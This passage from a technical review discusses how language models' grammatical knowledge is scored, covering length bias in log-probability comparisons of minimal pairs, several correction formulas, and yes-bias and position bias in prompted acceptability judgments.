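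The bias hardly affects RoBERTa, whose log-probabilities fall less steeply with length than those of the other models. The tokenizer can't fully explain this, because RoBERTa and GPT-2 use the same tokenization method with almost the same vocabulary size (50,265 and 50,257). Ueda and colleagues do not determine the cause.

Models that fill in hidden words also need special care, because splitting a word into pieces can inflate its score. If only "vapor" is hidden in "vaporized", the visible "ized" makes it much easier to guess. Ueda and colleagues therefore used a variant of the method that also hides the later pieces of the same word.

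FairBLiMP is a version of BLiMP designed to remove the bias at its source. A program changes the distinctive words of the unacceptable sentence until both sentences have the same number of tokens for all four models, and it drops the pair after ten failed attempts. On sentences testing which verbs can appear without an object, BERT trailed RoBERTa by 16.4 points and came last on the original BLiMP, but trailed by only 3.1 points and came second on FairBLiMP.

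GPT-2's average accuracy changed much less, rising by only about 0.6 points. Accuracy rose on 20 of the 32 sentence types listed and fell on 12. On one type it fell from 82.9% to 67.1%, so the original pairs had inflated the model's score there. Errors in the two directions mostly cancel in a BLiMP total, but not in the score for a single construction, which is what a linguist usually wants to know.

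Equalizing token counts requires a new set of pairs for each new set of models, so scores from different studies are no longer comparable. A simpler way is to discard the unequal pairs, as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does with BLiMP. This loses little in English, but it would leave fewer than 150 of the 331 pairs in JBLiMP.

Many researchers neither correct for token count nor exclude pairs whose counts differ. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for comparing tokenizers, scores BLiMP and MultiBLiMP with uncorrected sums of log-probabilities, even for pairs with unequal token counts. It follows the convention of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program.

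### Five corrections

The alternative is to keep the pairs and adjust the score. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in the sentence s. The simplest correction is the mean log-probability:

MeanLP(s) = LP(s) / n

It assumes that LP falls in proportion to length, so that an extra token costs as much as an average one. PenLP, which comes from Google's translation system of 2016, divides by something that grows more slowly:

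PenLP(s) = LP(s) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8

Going from 6 to 12 tokens doubles the divisor of MeanLP but multiplies that of PenLP by only 1.42. The 5 and the 0.8 are conventional values, and using them everywhere assumes that one curve suits all models and languages. The ZhoBLiMP paper proposes a version with a single adjustable exponent, the sub-linear length-normalized log-probability:

SLLN-LP(s) = LP(s) / n^α, with α between 0 and 1

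This is LP at α = 0 and MeanLP at α = 1. The assumption is that some exponent in between favours neither short nor long sentences.

The other two corrections also take word frequency into account. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which researchers mostly use to score sentences that don't come in pairs, is

SLOR(s) = (LP(s) − U(s)) / n

where U(s) adds up the log frequencies of the tokens in the model's training text. A sentence gets a high score if its tokens are more probable in this context than they are in general. SLOR assumes that the whole of U should come off, and that dividing by n then takes care of length. MORCELA replaces both assumptions with numbers fitted to human ratings, separately for each model:

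MORCELA(s) = (LP(s) − β · U(s) + γ) / n

MORCELA is the same as SLOR when β = 1 and γ = 0. It still assumes that acceptability depends linearly on these quantities, and fitting it requires a set of ratings.

In this invented example, the acceptable sentence has 6 tokens and an LP of −30, and the unacceptable one has 7 tokens and an LP of −31.5, so the acceptable sentence is about 4.5 times as probable. For SLOR and MORCELA, every token has a log frequency of −8, β is 0.645 and γ is 11.6. Researchers fitted these values of β and γ to a real model. The last column shows how many times as probable the acceptable sentence would have to be to get the higher score.

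| Scoring rule | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Higher score | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | −30 | −31.5 | Acceptable | Above 1 |
| MeanLP | −5.0 | −4.5 | Unacceptable | 148 |
| PenLP | −18.5 | −18.1 | Unacceptable | 9 |
| SLLN-LP, α = 0.5 | −12.2 | −11.9 | Unacceptable | 11 |
| SLLN-LP, α = 0.3 | −17.53 | −17.57 | Acceptable | 4 |
| SLOR | 3.0 | 3.5 | Unacceptable | 148 |
| MORCELA | 2.1 | 2.3 | Unacceptable | 21 |

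LP ranks the pair correctly, but most of the corrections do not. Suppose the sentences share five tokens with a total surprisal (negative log-probability) of 24 in both. The remaining word has a surprisal of 6 in the acceptable sentence. In the unacceptable one, it splits into two pieces with surprisals of 7.3 and 0.2, the second being low because hardly anything else could follow the first. The total is 30 for the acceptable sentence and 31.5 for the unacceptable one, so LP favors the acceptable sentence. MeanLP reverses the ranking because the second piece adds only 0.2 to the total but counts as a full token in the division, giving the unacceptable sentence a mean of 4.5, compared with 5 for the acceptable one. SLOR also ranks the pair incorrectly, because it subtracts each token's unigram surprisal, which is 8 for the second piece.

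A token raises the mean log-probability whenever its own log-probability is above the average so far, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict. Dividing by n would be about right if the extra token were a separate word of ordinary difficulty, but n counts both kinds of token the same way.

The same rules would correct the result for the pair about ice. MeanLP scores "That ice vaporized" at −7.2 and "\*That ice resembles" at −8.6, and PenLP scores them at −23.9 and −24.9. The acceptable sentence is the longer one in this pair, so a rule that favours long sentences happens to choose correctly.

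In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) found the overcorrection in real models. They tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, using models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starts. For some verbs, the plural form, such as "admire", is one token and the singular, "admires", is two.

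When they summed the log-probabilities of the verb's tokens, the models at first preferred the short plural form almost regardless of the subject, and gradually learned to choose according to the subject. Length was only part of the reason for the early preference, since "admire" is also nine times as frequent as "admires" in the training text, and one-token verbs showed a similar pattern. When they took the mean instead, the two-token singular scored higher in every case after the early stages of training. Scoring by the mean would therefore count the models as right for every singular subject and wrong for every plural one, hiding everything the models had learned about agreement.

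Michaelov and Arnett averaged over the verb alone, so the extra token made up half the tokens in the average. The distortion is smaller when the average covers a whole sentence. Studies still differ in whether they sum or average token log-probabilities, and Michaelov and Arnett cite Hu and Levy for the sum and Jumelet and colleagues for the mean.

### Fitting the correction to the model

Dividing by n may be too strong a correction. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) introduced MORCELA to estimate how strong the correction should be and whether one setting suits all models. The study used 1,450 English sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, with human ratings on a seven-point scale. It fitted β and γ to best predict these ratings from the probabilities of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and OPT models with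 125 million to 30 billion.

Every fitted γ was well above zero, the value that SLOR assumes. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. With γ = 11.6, a 6-token sentence gains 1.9 and a 7-token sentence gains 1.7. This offsets part of the advantage that dividing by length gives long sentences, so division alone overcorrects. Across the Pythia family, γ rose from 8.2 in the smallest model to between 11 and 12 in the largest, so division alone suits large models even less than small ones.

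The frequency correction was also too strong. As model size increased, β fell from about 0.9 to 0.645 in the Pythia models and from 0.74 to 0.61 in OPT. Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in general but not in an article about that compound. They checked this explanation on about 100 million tokens of text that the Pythia models had not trained on. In larger models, a token's probability depended less on its overall frequency, and those models also tended to need a smaller β.

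Fitting both values raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR and up to 0.33 over plain LP. The correlation reached 0.66 in the largest Pythia model, compared with a ceiling of about 0.86, the correlation between two random halves of the human raters. Most of the gain came from γ. Fitting β alone improved the correlation little or not at all, so SLOR's handling of length was the bigger fault.

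These numbers come from predicting ratings of single sentences, so they may not be the best ones for choosing between two sentences in a pair. Frequency should matter less within a pair because the two sentences share most of their words. SLOR and MORCELA also require token frequencies from the training text, which companies seldom publish. For this reason, Ide and colleagues left SLOR out of their comparison, and Tjuatja and colleagues estimated the frequencies for OPT from text that the 30-billion-parameter OPT model generated.

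*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* reports the most direct test on pairs. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained three versions of a 160-million-parameter model on the same Chinese text, changing only the tokenizer. One version used the tokenizer from a Chinese version of Llama, one used a tokenizer that merges characters into words, and one treated each character as a token. They then scored all 35,400 pairs in ZhoBLiMP with every scoring rule. They measured bias by averaging how far the accuracy in each of the two groups of unequal pairs was from the accuracy on equal pairs.

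| Scoring rule | Equal tokens | Acceptable longer | Acceptable shorter | Mean accuracy, three models | Mean bias, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 88.2% | 60.8% | 95.6% | 83.4% | 19.7 points |
| MeanLP | 88.2% | 96.8% | 66.2% | 82.6% | 16.3 points |
| PenLP | 88.2% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 3.4 points |
| SLLN-LP, α = 0.5 | 88.2% | 81.6% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 3.9 points |
| SLOR | 90.0% | 88.1% | 79.6% | 84.8% | 7.9 points |
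| MORCELA | 90.1% | 82.3% | 88.5% | 86.2% | 5.2 points |

The three columns after the vertical line are for the model with the Llama tokenizer. The first four scoring rules agree on pairs of equal length because dividing both scores by the same number can't change their order. On pairs of unequal length, LP and MeanLP err in opposite directions by similar amounts. PenLP, an older formula, removes most of the bias, and the new SLLN-LP does no better. Liu and colleagues prefer SLLN-LP, their own formula, because it is simpler.

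MORCELA has the highest accuracy, but its two parameters were tuned separately for each model. With the character tokenizer, it still scored 91.0% on pairs where the acceptable sentence was longer and 74.9% on pairs where the acceptable sentence was shorter.

The measure of bias is valid only if the three groups of pairs are equally difficult, and they may well not be. Pairs that test ellipsis, for instance, are hard for these models and tend to differ in length. If one group is harder, a rule that makes all three accuracies equal introduces an error. Choosing α by this measure also tunes the scoring rule on pairs whose answers the researcher already has, which tends to make the rule look better than it is.

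The best exponent also varies between collections. Liu and colleagues found that it was between 0.4 and 0.6 on ZhoBLiMP for every model size they trained, but between 0.2 and 0.4 on BLiMP and 1.0 on the Dutch collection. The Japanese results resembled those on ZhoBLiMP but were unstable because there were so few pairs. They suspect that the exponent depends more on the data or the language than on the model.

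How the pairs were built may explain part of this. BLiMP matches the number of words in each pair, so an extra token is a piece of a word and often lowers the log-probability only slightly, and a mild length correction is enough. ZhoBLiMP doesn't match word counts, so an extra token is more often a whole word. This would also fit Ide and colleagues' finding that plain LP beat both MeanLP and PenLP for every model they tested on BLiMP. This explanation doesn't account for why the Dutch pairs need full division by length.

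The choice of scoring rule can change which model scores higher. Under LP, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, scores 86.4% on ZhoBLiMP, and the 160-million-parameter model with the Llama tokenizer scores 85.6%. Under SLLN-LP, the smaller model leads by 87.0% to 86.7%. A lead of one or two percentage points between models with different tokenizers is therefore weak evidence of greater grammatical knowledge.

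### Why yes/no answers largely escape

Yes/no prompting uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word after the whole prompt. The sentence's tokens are part of the context for that prediction, and their own log-probabilities are not summed. An extra token therefore adds no negative term, and the score needs no length normalization.

Ide and colleagues tested whether this works in practice. They compared yes/no scores with a method they call in-template LP, which puts each sentence after a line such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." and computes the log-probability of the whole text. For each pair they took the number of tokens in the acceptable sentence minus the number in the unacceptable one, and correlated it with success (1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one). The figures are averages over the models:

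| Collection | Yes/no answers | In-template LP | In-template PenLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | −0.019 | −0.118 | 0.094 |
| CLiMP (Chinese) | 0.051 | −0.135 | 0.182 |

The negative correlations for in-template LP mean that it fails more often when the acceptable sentence is longer. PenLP overcorrects and reverses the sign, and on the Chinese pairs its correlation is further from zero than that of the uncorrected score. The correlations for yes/no answers stay close to zero in both languages. The correlations look small even for in-template LP because most BLiMP pairs have equal token counts, and a bias that affects a minority of pairs can't produce a large correlation over all of them.

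Tokenization could still bias yes/no answers slightly and indirectly. A model may represent a rare word split into several tokens less well than a common word, and then judge the sentence less reliably. The Chinese figure of 0.051 does not rule out such an effect.

A probability comparison can also cancel out differences in sentence length. Ide and colleagues put both sentences into one text, which states that sentence A is acceptable and sentence B is not, and compared its probability with that of the same text with the sentences swapped. Both versions contain the same sentences, so their total length is the same. The method did worse than in-template LP for every model, perhaps because the models have trouble keeping track of the labels A and B.

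Length bias doesn't explain why yes/no prompting and in-template LP do well on different parts of grammar. If it did, yes/no prompting should have its biggest advantage on the sentence types where the acceptable sentence tends to be longer. Across BLiMP's 67 types, Ide and colleagues found either no correlation or a weak one in the opposite direction.

### Beginnings, endings and spaces

Scores can also depend on how a paper handles the first token, which has no text before it to condition on. Papers often leave such decisions to an appendix. *TokEval* puts the special token that marks the start of a text before each sentence, as in the training data, and then scores every token of the sentence. Tjuatja and colleagues did the same for OPT. Pythia was trained without such a token, so for that model Tjuatja and colleagues left the first token out of LP, U and n.

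Whether the first token is scored matters for pairs that differ in their first word, such as "No students have ever lived here" and "\*Most students have ever lived here". If it is scored, LP partly reflects how often a text begins with "No" rather than "Most", which doesn't measure knowledge that "ever" needs a negation. If it isn't, the comparison starts at "students".

The end of the sentence can matter more. "That ice resembles" is a grammatical beginning of "That ice resembles glass" and becomes an error only when the sentence stops there. In the pair from Ueda and colleagues, the model's response to the error appeared entirely at the full stop.

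*From Babble to Words* (2024) tested models trained on speech sounds written as a continuous stream. Some BLiMP items were not meaningful tests for these models until the researchers added a marker to the end of each sentence. The marker raised these models' scores but made little difference to models trained on ordinary spelling, probably because their sentences already ended with a full stop.

Many vocabularies attach each space to the token that follows it, so a token shows where a word begins but not where it ends. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the probabilities of all possible next words can then add up to more than 1. It proposes counting the space as part of the word before it. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) works out the general mathematics, including for tokenizers that mark the ends of words instead.

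Tokenization can invalidate a comparison of single words in a grammar test. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "disgusts" into " disgust" and "s". The probability of " disgust" then covers every continuation, including "disgusts" and "disgusted". The probability of "disgusts" is this probability multiplied by the probability of "s", so it can never be higher. On "This casserole disgusts Kayla", a comparison of the two verb forms would count the model wrong however well it knew agreement. Scoring the whole sentence avoids this because it includes the probability of " Kayla" straight after " disgust", which is low if the model expects "s" there.

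## What a yes or no answer measures

Token counts barely affect yes/no answers, but those answers depend on more than a model's knowledge of grammar. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model has to treat the text as a question to answer, know what "grammatical" means, assess the sentence, and express that assessment as "Yes" or "No". Only the assessment draws on knowledge of sentence structure, but a failure at any step can produce a wrong answer.

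A base model may not answer at all. The word "grammatical" can also mislead. Dentella and colleagues label as grammatical a sentence containing "the child who the lawnmower had startled", but admit that sticklers would reject it for using "who" instead of "whom". A model that learned what counts as correct from style guides might answer No for the same reason, even if it had analysed the clauses perfectly.

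A yes or no answer also requires a cut-off, because acceptability comes in degrees. Two models that rank a set of sentences in the same order can therefore give different answers for many of them if their cut-offs differ.

### Three scoring rules

Under the written-answer rule, researchers grade the word that the model writes, so they need only a chat window. But a chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, according to the probabilities it assigns them, so the same question can get different answers. Some replies contain neither a yes nor a no.

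Under the fixed-threshold rule, researchers grade each sentence separately and count the answer as Yes if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No".

Ide and colleagues used the within-pair rule, which counts a pair as correct if P(Yes) is higher for the acceptable sentence. White and Arase (2026) used the same rule in *FreqBLiMP*, a version of BLiMP with controlled word frequencies.

Suppose that P(Yes) is 0.90 for the good sentence of a pair and 0.70 for the bad one, and that P(No) makes up the rest:

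| Scoring rule | Good sentence | Bad sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, drawn in line with the probabilities | Right 90% of the time | Right 30% of the time | 60% on average |
| Fixed threshold | Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) | 50% |
| Within pair | 0.90 | 0.70 | Pair correct |

The same probabilities give a score of 50%, 60% or 100%, depending on the scoring rule. (If the model always writes the likelier word, the written-answer rule also gives 50%.) A yes/no accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which rule it used.

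Sometimes the same rule appears in a different form. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models know which word to stress, as in "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" against "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY". A model got a pair right if

log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

where "good" and "bad" stand for the prompts containing each sentence. Moving the terms around gives

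P(Yes | good) / P(No | good) > P(Yes | bad) / P(No | bad)

The odds of a Yes must be higher for the good sentence than for the bad one, which is the same as the within-pair rule. In the example, the odds are 9 for the good sentence and 2.3 for the bad one.

Collections such as CoLA have no pairs, so a researcher who wants to measure accuracy has to choose a threshold. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They compare every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one and count how often the acceptable sentence scores higher, with ties counting as half. Forty sentences of each kind give 1,600 comparisons. Most of these are between sentences with quite different words, so AUC is usually a harder test than the within-pair rule.

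### Separating sensitivity from bias

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. An operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker will miss none but raise many false alarms. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the operator can distinguish aircraft from noise, from response bias, which is how readily the operator reports an aircraft. In a grammaticality judgment task, the judge reports acceptable sentences instead of aircraft.

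The simplest version assumes that each sentence produces a value on an internal scale. The values of acceptable sentences follow one bell curve and those of unacceptable sentences another, with the same spread. The judge says yes whenever the value is above a cut-off. If H is the share of acceptable sentences that get a yes and F the share of unacceptable ones that do, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

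The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the centres of the two curves. A judge who can't tell the sentences apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres, and a negative value means a bias towards yes.

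A judge who says yes to 90% of good sentences and 70% of bad ones has z values of 1.28 and 0.52, so d′ is about 0.76 and c about −0.90. The judge is right on 90% of the good sentences and 30% of the bad ones, so balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 60%.

If the judge moved the cut-off to the midpoint and kept the same sensitivity, accuracy would be Φ(d′/2), or about 65%, where Φ is the inverse of z. In a forced choice, the judge compares two values with each other rather than one value with a cut-off. Their difference averages d′, with a standard deviation of √2, so accuracy rises to Φ(d′/√2), or about 70%. The theory gives the same 70% for AUC, and all of these scores reflect the same ability to tell good sentences from bad.

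Two judges can also have the same accuracy but differ in sensitivity. A second judge, who says yes to 60% of good sentences and 40% of bad ones, has the same balanced accuracy as the first, 60%, but no bias and a d′ of only 0.51.

The 70% figure assumes that the two values vary independently. The sentences in a minimal pair share most of their words, so anything other than grammaticality that raises or lowers one sentence's value probably does the same to the other. A judge could therefore do better than 70% on such pairs. The theory also assumes one cut-off for the whole test. If a model's cut-off differs between kinds of sentence, pooling them makes its sensitivity look lower than it is.

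### The experiment of 2023

The best-known evidence for a yes-bias on grammar comes from Dentella and colleagues' test of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Their 80 sentences covered eight areas, each with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences:

- agreement with a misleading noun nearby
- reflexives and other pronouns
- clauses nested inside clauses
- comparatives
- superfluous pronouns in relative clauses
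- words such as "ever" that need a negation
- the order of adjectives
- the order of adverbs

Some of the errors are easy to overlook. In one sentence about an athlete's stolen trophy, two nested clauses make it hard to notice that the verb "won" is missing.

The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", followed by a test sentence. They asked about each sentence ten times, in random order, with the models on default settings. This gave 800 answers per model, which they graded by the written-answer rule. For comparison, they recruited 80 native speakers online. Each person judged the ten sentences from one area ten times each, pressing C for correct or N for not correct.

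The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time. None of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Humans and models did not differ reliably on the grammatical sentences, but humans were far better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones.

Because half of the sentences were grammatical, the published accuracies and yes-rates are enough to estimate sensitivity and bias:

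| Model | Accuracy | Yes answers | d′ | c | Accuracy with the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 0.47 | −0.26 | 59% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 0.64 | −1.30 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 0.45 | −0.69 | 59% |

The model with the lowest accuracy, text-davinci-003, has the highest measured sensitivity (d′). It answered yes to about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones, and this strong bias toward yes hides most of whatever ability it has to tell them apart. However, the differences in d′ are small for a set of 80 sentences and may be due to chance.

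The last column shows that without any bias, the models would still have scored only about 60%, so the yes-bias, though real, explains little of the poor result. Yes/no answers alone can't show whether the models were bad at assessing these sentences or the question failed to elicit their grammatical knowledge.

Agreement was the only area of grammar in which the models rejected ungrammatical sentences more often than chance. On grammatical sentences with nested clauses, they performed at chance despite their tendency to say yes.

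Dentella and colleagues also measured how often answers to the same sentence changed. They counted oscillations, where an answer differs from the previous one, and deviations, the number of times in ten that the model gave its less frequent answer. YNYNYNYNYN and YYYYYNNNNN both have five deviations, but the first has nine oscillations and the second has one. The models had an 18% to 26% likelihood of oscillating and averaged 1.84 deviations per sentence. People were steadier on ungrammatical sentences and became more consistent as the test went on. The researchers infer from the models' instability that no rule or strategy, right or wrong, was guiding the answers.

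That inference is too strong. Suppose a model's P(Yes) for a sentence is always 0.87 and it draws each answer independently. Two answers in a row will then differ 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 23% of the time, although the model has not changed. When the researchers kept only the more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, as one would expect if random draws had been hiding a steadier preference. People who see the same ten sentences ten times in about nine minutes can also remember what they answered before.

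Dentella and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from developers building in yes as a default answer, or from training text that contains far more grammatical than ungrammatical English. They call both ideas speculation.

### The reanalysis of 2024

The reply by Hu and colleagues contains two tests that are easy to confuse, because both use Dentella and colleagues' sentences and both favour the models. One is a minimal-pair test, which compares each original sentence with a matching counterpart without asking the model any questions. On this test, the two davinci models scored at or near 100% on everything except nested clauses.

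Hu and colleagues then correlated the difference in surprisal between each original sentence and its counterpart with the share of people who had accepted the original. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, so people tended to accept a sentence more often when its surprisal was lower relative to its counterpart's. These correlations are strong for such a small and difficult set, but part of their strength comes from the models' near-perfect scores. If a model ranks almost every pair correctly, the difference is negative for nearly all grammatical originals and positive for nearly all ungrammatical ones, and people accept the grammatical ones more often. Correlations calculated separately for grammatical and ungrammatical originals would be better evidence that the models also capture finer degrees of acceptability.

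The other test does use written answers to questions. Dentella and colleagues had let the models reply freely but given people two keys to press. Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction as the people, to respond with C or N, and graded the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the two davinci models. The yes-bias disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels more often than people did, while both davinci models stayed near chance.

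Text-davinci-003 lost its bias but gained almost no accuracy, which fits the estimates in the table and is what one would expect if low sensitivity was the main problem. Removing the bias took only a small change to the task. The models still had to accept or reject a sentence, but they no longer had to write "yes" or "no", so the bias must have depended at least partly on the form of the answer.

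In *Reply to Hu et al.*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object to how Hu and colleagues graded the answers. One model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted this as a correct answer of C. The objection is fair, since the model seems to have continued the text instead of judging it. But Leivada and colleagues quote only this case, so it is hard to say how much such replies affected the scores. They also dispute whether pairs are a fair test.

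A bias estimate also depends on the labels. Hu and colleagues point out that people split into two groups on the sentences with pronouns. One group's answers matched the labels, while the other group accepted every sentence, including those with "themselves" for a single person, which is normal for many speakers. The second group has a yes-bias when measured against the labels, but its members may speak a different variety of English.

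In a follow-up study, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) tested two newer models, Bard and ChatGPT-4, in September 2023. They used the sentences from four difficult areas, with the same question and the written-answer rule. ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. The model scored 93.5% on grammatical sentences, which implies about 67% on ungrammatical ones.

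The figures for ChatGPT-4 give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about −0.5, so the model was several times as sensitive as its predecessors but still favoured yes. Removing this bias would have raised its accuracy to about 84%. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT-4 does not show the yes-bias because it was above chance on ungrammatical sentences, but a sensitive judge can be above chance on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and still be biased. The sentences were public before the test, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have seen them in training.

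OpenAI and Google have long since replaced every model in these studies. The results still show how much the question and the scoring rule can matter, but they can't be used to judge a current model's grammatical knowledge.

### Measuring and correcting the bias

Psychologists have long known that people, especially children, tend to say yes regardless of the question. They may want to agree with the person asking, or they may have heard yes more often than no. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, reasoned that language models could help decide between these explanations, because models learn from the distribution of words and are under no social pressure.

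They tested 16 open models from four families, Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo. In each family they used two sizes, and a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size. The roughly 4,000 questions were about the world, not about grammar. Some asked about properties ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?"), and others gave a sentence of context first. The right answer was yes for half of them. Using the fixed-threshold rule, they measured bias as

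Bias = (number of yes answers − number of no answers) / number of questions

which runs from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes).

The models were biased, but not consistently towards yes. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families favoured yes on the questions about properties, and three switched to no on the questions with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples turned a slight yes-bias in the MPT models into a no-bias. Instruction-tuned versions were less biased on average than their base versions. These results count against the idea that a surplus of yes in the training text biases every model in the same direction, and against treating the yes-bias of 2023 as a general property of language models.

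They also tried two corrections. The generic one measures how probable Yes and No are when no question comes before them, and subtracts those log-probabilities from the model's answers. It worked badly. In one condition it reversed the average bias and left it about as large as before, and with prompts that contained only the question it lowered accuracy on both sets. The specific correction estimates the bias from a sample of the questions themselves:

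c* = ½ · (average log P(Yes) − average log P(No))

It then lowers log P(Yes) by c* and raises log P(No) by the same amount for every remaining question, to align the two averages. (The asterisk distinguishes c* from the criterion c.) This removed nearly all the bias, and accuracy rose by 1% to 7% of its original value.

In the earlier pair, where P(Yes) was 0.90 and 0.70, averaging over the two sentences gives a c* of about 0.76. After the correction, P(Yes) is 0.66 for the good sentence and 0.34 for the bad one, so the fixed-threshold rule now counts both answers as right. The within-pair rule had already counted the pair as correct, and no correction of this kind can change that result, because it shifts the log-odds of every sentence by the same amount and so preserves their order. In signal detection terms, the correction changes the cut-off but not the sensitivity.

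*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) applied a similar method to 12 newer open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. On questions about arithmetic, stories and general knowledge, the models leaned moderately towards no. The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions about short stories and was right on 59%. Correcting for the bias raised its accuracy to about 88%. The correction made no difference for the tuned version on questions about properties, where its answers already had almost no bias.

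When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction estimated in one setting to a different model or prompt, it kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases, and in about 22% when they applied it to a different dataset. Anyone who uses the fixed-threshold rule on grammar would therefore need to estimate the bias again for each model and prompt, from labelled sentences of the same kind. About 100 questions were enough in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests. The sample should contain equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Most sentences in CoLA are acceptable, so a sample with the same proportions would make an accurate judge look biased towards yes, and the correction would introduce errors.

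### Wording and order

The form of a question can create or remove a bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the question the same but changed the answer options from a neutral A and B to yes and no. In English, the change increased the answers equivalent to no by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. People tend to err toward yes. The models were classifying texts, not judging grammar, so the size of the effect may differ for grammar judgments.

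The evidence on how prompt wording affects grammar judgments is mixed. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, to choose between sentences from the linguistics literature. They used three versions of the prompt. One addressed the model as a linguist and gave detailed instructions, another gave short instructions and addressed it as an ordinary participant, and the third split the short version between the system prompt and the user's message. The version made little difference overall. But all three asked for the same kind of choice, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the question or the possible answers change.

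Pasternak also used two wordings for each type of prompt, one of which let the model complete the phrase "My answer is". For the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, one forced-choice wording clearly outperformed sentence probabilities and the other did not, so a researcher who had tried only one wording could have reached either conclusion.

Forced-choice prompting removes the need to say yes, but it introduces a position bias, a tendency to pick the sentence in a particular place or with a particular label. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders. Suppose a model answers "A" with probability 0.95 when the good sentence is A, and with probability 0.60 when the good sentence is B. If the researcher grades each answer separately, the model is right once and wrong once. Pasternak instead adds the log-probabilities of the two right answers and compares the total with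 that of the two wrong answers. This is equivalent to comparing the products of the probabilities, which are 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for the right answers and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the wrong ones, so the model gets the pair right. The preference for A affects both products equally, so it cancels out.

Researchers who see only the written answers can't do this. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) uses pairs partly because it found a yes-bias when it showed single sentences. It presents each pair three times, with the good sentence first, with it second, and in random order, then averages the results. Averaging prevents a bias toward one position from inflating the score, but it doesn't recover the model's underlying preference between the sentences. A model that always answers "A" scores about 50% however well it could tell the sentences apart.

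Signal detection theory predicts that, once biases are cancelled, forced-choice prompting and yes/no prompting scored with the within-pair rule will be equally accurate, because both compare two values. But in Pasternak's results for 17 instruction-tuned models, forced choice generally did better, especially in the larger models, with a best score of 95.3%. The yes/no prompts did poorly even though the scoring had removed any general preference for yes.

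Sensitivity itself must therefore differ between the two prompts. Pasternak suggests that seeing both sentences helps the model identify what to compare, and that better yes/no prompts might close some of the gap. This explanation is plausible for these sentences in particular, because "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is fine on its own and becomes odd only as an answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" A model that sees it without the other sentence may not detect that the capital letters matter. An ordinary agreement error is easier to recognize without a comparison, so the gap may be smaller for such errors.

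### Current models

Checking whether current models still have a yes-bias on grammar requires knowing how often they accept grammatical sentences and how often they accept ungrammatical ones. Recent studies seldom report both rates, partly because many now use the within-pair rule, which hides both the bias and its effects.

Under that rule, a general preference for yes or no can't lower a model's score, so a low score must have another cause. White and Arase found that the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested, a base model, got 56.4% of pairs right with yes/no prompting when the words were common and 49.4% when they were very rare. It got 76% to 78% of the same pairs right on sentence log-probability, so its low yes/no scores came at least partly from trouble with the question.

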